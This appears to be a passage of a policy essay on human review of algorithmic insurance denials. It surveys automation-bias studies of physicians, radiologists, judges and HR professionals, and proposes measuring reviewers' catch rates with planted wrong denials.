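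The study was retrospective, so it could not test which of these advantages mattered most. It also counted a label as wrong when it differed from the tool's own corrected score, which does not establish whether a child was in danger. The fault was probably easier to catch than most software faults, because the missing history was in records the workers already used. Reading the records would not have exposed a mistake in the criteria themselves, such as the one-year wait for a follow-up MRI.

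### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. He acknowledged the Allegheny result but cited a good deal of contrary evidence.

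Some of that evidence concerns people who deferred to software too much. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a match that was plainly wrong. Green does not give an override rate for either police force.

His evidence from courts is about people who override often and badly. American judges regularly reject software's advice to release defendants before trial, which keeps more people in jail. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random, like those at the third imaginary insurer.

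Even reviewers with fairly good judgement can make more mistakes than they fix when the software is usually right. If 50 of 1,000 proposed denials are wrong, reviewers who reverse 40% of the wrong denials and 5% of the correct ones will fix 20 mistakes and make about 48 new ones. They are eight times as likely to reverse a wrong denial as a correct one, but there are 19 times as many correct denials, and that ratio rises as the software improves.

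The two kinds of mistake have different consequences, however. Each of the 20 corrections gives a patient care she was entitled to, while each of the 48 new mistakes makes the insurer pay for care it could have refused. Many patients would consider that a good trade, but their insurer might not, and we can't tell which of them is right from a study that reports only overall accuracy.

Green also argues that oversight is close to impossible, because organizations adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then expect the same staff to spot its bad predictions. This objection is strong when the software forecasts something, such as how many days a patient will need in a nursing home, but weaker when the reviewer has to check a fact, such as whether the file contains a letter about physiotherapy. De-Arteaga and colleagues made a similar distinction. In the research they reviewed,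 people tended to over-rely on software in diagnostic tasks, where somebody could in principle know the answer, and to ignore it in forecasting tasks. Medical necessity decisions often involve both kinds of task.

The part of Green's argument about blame may apply best to insurance. After the Detroit arrest, the police chief said the facial recognition had not failed and blamed a "horrible investigation." Green thinks oversight rules encourage this by making front-line staff responsible for tools their superiors chose. An insurer could likewise blame the medical director who signed a denial, even if it had given her a finished draft and four minutes to review it.

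He proposes that before government agencies use a tool, they should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that people can effectively oversee it, and then obtain public approval. The proposal does not extend to private insurers, but it would cover WISeR. Before starting that pilot, CMS would have had to test whether the companies' clinicians could catch wrong refusals.

### Recruiters and lenders who ignored good and bad advice alike

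The tools in these older studies mostly produced a score or a match. More recent experiments have also tested recommendations with reasons. In several of these experiments, the researchers had planted the mistakes, so they knew which recommendations were wrong.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on human oversight in the summer of 2023, and the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) later presented it to policymakers. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose which person to hire or lend to. The applicants had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended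 on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The researchers had 460 of the professionals work without AI, gave 474 advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and gave 477 advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. They told those who received advice which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

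The warning did not change how often participants followed the AI. They were as likely to take advice from the discriminatory AI as from the fair one, and they took little from either. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI.

The professionals rejected nearly half of the generic AI's strongest recommendations, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion, the reverse of automation bias. But the AI's bias still affected the results. Professionals who worked alone had tended to favour women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women and against Italians. An override rate of 45% at an insurer would make its reviewers look independent, but they might be protecting patients no better than these professionals protected the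 applicants.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers is a small sample, but a medical director might think the same way. A reviewer who believes her job is to represent the insurer could lean towards denial even if nobody has ever threatened her.

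### Physicians who received wrong advice

Trials with physicians are closer to insurance review because they involve medical records and people trained to judge them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

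Half of the physicians received the suggestions unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to then marked the answers. The physicians with unchanged suggestions scored 84.9% on average and those with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The first group named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

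Those averages include the three cases without errors. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the physicians' scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

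An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated around 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

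Experience helped, which supports laws requiring a reviewer from the right specialty. But even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of these mammograms.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, found much less automation bias. The bias appeared in its purest form about 7% of the time, and the AI improved participants' performance overall. The studies define and measure the bias differently, so averaging their results would be a mistake. Still, the range suggests that people's ability to resist wrong advice depends heavily on the task and on how they receive the advice.

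### Which remedies have worked?

Mello proposes reviewing complex requests without the AI's summary or recommendation. Green thought a similar step promising because studies had found that people can work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision first. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Physicians in both arrangements did better than those with conventional resources, so the order may matter less than Mello assumes, at least when the AI is mostly right.

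Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, show that a physician who decides first can still be misled by AI. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. After answering alone, each physician saw the answer and cited sources from an AI system called CORA, and could then change their own answer. Seeing CORA's answers raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

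When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases. Physicians did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. But the result is a concern for insurance, where a recommendation to deny normally cites a guideline. In the shoulder MRI example, a physician who checked the guideline would have found that it supported the software's recommendation, because the mistake was in the software's information about the patient.

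Recording reviewers' opinions before they see the software's recommendation is useful even if it doesn't change their final decisions. Chanda and colleagues could count the spoiled answers only because they had recorded each physician's initial opinion. An insurer that did the same could count how often reviewers switched from approving care to denying it after seeing the recommendation.

Explanations have often failed to help people catch an algorithm's mistakes. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered a second time after seeing a model's answer and a third time after seeing its reasoning. Showing the reasoning did not help when the model's answer was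 biased, although the estimates were very imprecise. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. This is a problem for rules that expect a reviewer to understand the system's logic, as the ICO's draft guidance does, because a reviewer could understand an argument and still miss a false fact in it.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. As in the earlier trial in Pakistan, the physicians had six cases, and three of the AI's recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light whose colour depended on the average rating three other AI models had given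 the recommendation.

The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). Because they received both kinds of information, the trial cannot show which one helped. The method could also fail when all the models make the same mistake, and a green light might then make a wrong denial more convincing. Still, an insurer could use it to tell reviewers which denials to spend ten minutes on instead of four.

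Evidence on the effect of time pressure is limited. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. But participants' performance fell by more than time pressure alone would explain, so the bias seems to have lowered it more when they were in a hurry.

Effort may matter as much as time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations that they believed an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. Former Cigna medical directors described a similar imbalance with their "click and close" denials. An insurer could reduce that imbalance cheaply by having its software draft both the approval and denial letters.

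Accountability can reduce automation bias, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. The effect must depend on what people are accountable for. A reviewer has a reason to read the file if she expects someone to check that she did, but a reason to follow the forecast if her manager checks only whether she matched it.

Training helps somewhat, but Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. The 20-hour course in Pakistan did not protect the physicians who took it. Practice on known mistakes differs from a general course because the reviewer decides a case and then learns that the denial was wrong and which page of the file showed it. The professionals in the Commission's experiment asked for this kind of feedback. None of these trials tested it, although it would be easy to test.

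### How far the results apply to insurance

Insurers' reviewers may be less prone to automation bias than the average participant in an experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something resembling their real work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. The survey suggests that many participants follow bad advice because they have no incentive to check it.

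Medical directors are experts doing their real work, but their incentives may discourage them from reversing denials. Cigna timed its reviewers, and the plaintiffs in Lokken allege that naviHealth disciplined staff who departed from its predictions. The physicians in these trials could disagree with the AI without penalty. The results are best read as showing what people do when they are free to disagree, and reviewers who fear for their jobs would probably catch fewer wrong denials.

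The mix of cases also differs. In both trials in Pakistan, some physicians received recommendations that were wrong half the time. A reviewer whose software is wrong once in 50 cases may stop looking for mistakes, as the radiologists perhaps did after ten good suggestions in a row. But a reviewer who sees the same kinds of request for years may learn where the software tends to fail, which nobody could learn from six cases in 75 minutes.

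The finding that access to the file helps probably applies best to insurance review, because it held in quite different settings. The Allegheny workers caught missing information because they could open the original records. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while background information about the patient did. An insurer might improve decisions more by showing reviewers the whole chart than by buying a better model.

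### Measuring the catch rate with planted denials

An insurer could measure how well its own reviewers catch mistakes by planting some, as the researchers did. It would take closed cases in which an outside panel had agreed that the patient qualified for the care, change the names and dates, attach a recommendation to deny, and add the cases to the reviewers' ordinary queue. The catch rate, *d*, would be the share of these recommendations that the reviewers reversed.

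The insurer would have to block any letter from going out, and it should tell reviewers that some of their cases are tests without saying which. Otherwise the reviewers might reasonably feel tricked.

If reviewers reversed 80 of 200 planted wrong denials, their catch rate would be 40%. The panel could then examine 1,000 real denials, of which reviewers had overridden 50, and might find that 32 overrides corrected a wrong denial and 18 reversed a right one. At a 40% catch rate, the 32 corrections would imply that the software had proposed about 80 wrong denials and that about 48 patients received one. The panel could not have estimated these figures from the 5% override rate alone.

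The estimate is rough because, with only 200 planted cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 47%, which would put wrong denials between about 68 and 97. A bigger danger is that the planted mistakes might be too obvious. If reviewers catch 40% of the planted mistakes but only 20% of the real ones, the software proposed 160 wrong denials and the estimate would include only half of them. The panel should build the planted cases from denials that insurers issued and later had to reverse, including some that depended on a single page in a long file.

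An insurer could plant wrong denials among reviewers' real cases, under the same time limits. Having reviewers decide old cases again in a separate exercise would be simpler, but they would know that their answers could not affect their targets. The insurer could also measure a target's effect by suspending it for a randomly chosen half of its reviewers. If the reviewers without a target caught 60% of the planted denials and the others caught 40%, the target would be causing reviewers to miss 20 more of every 100 wrong denials.
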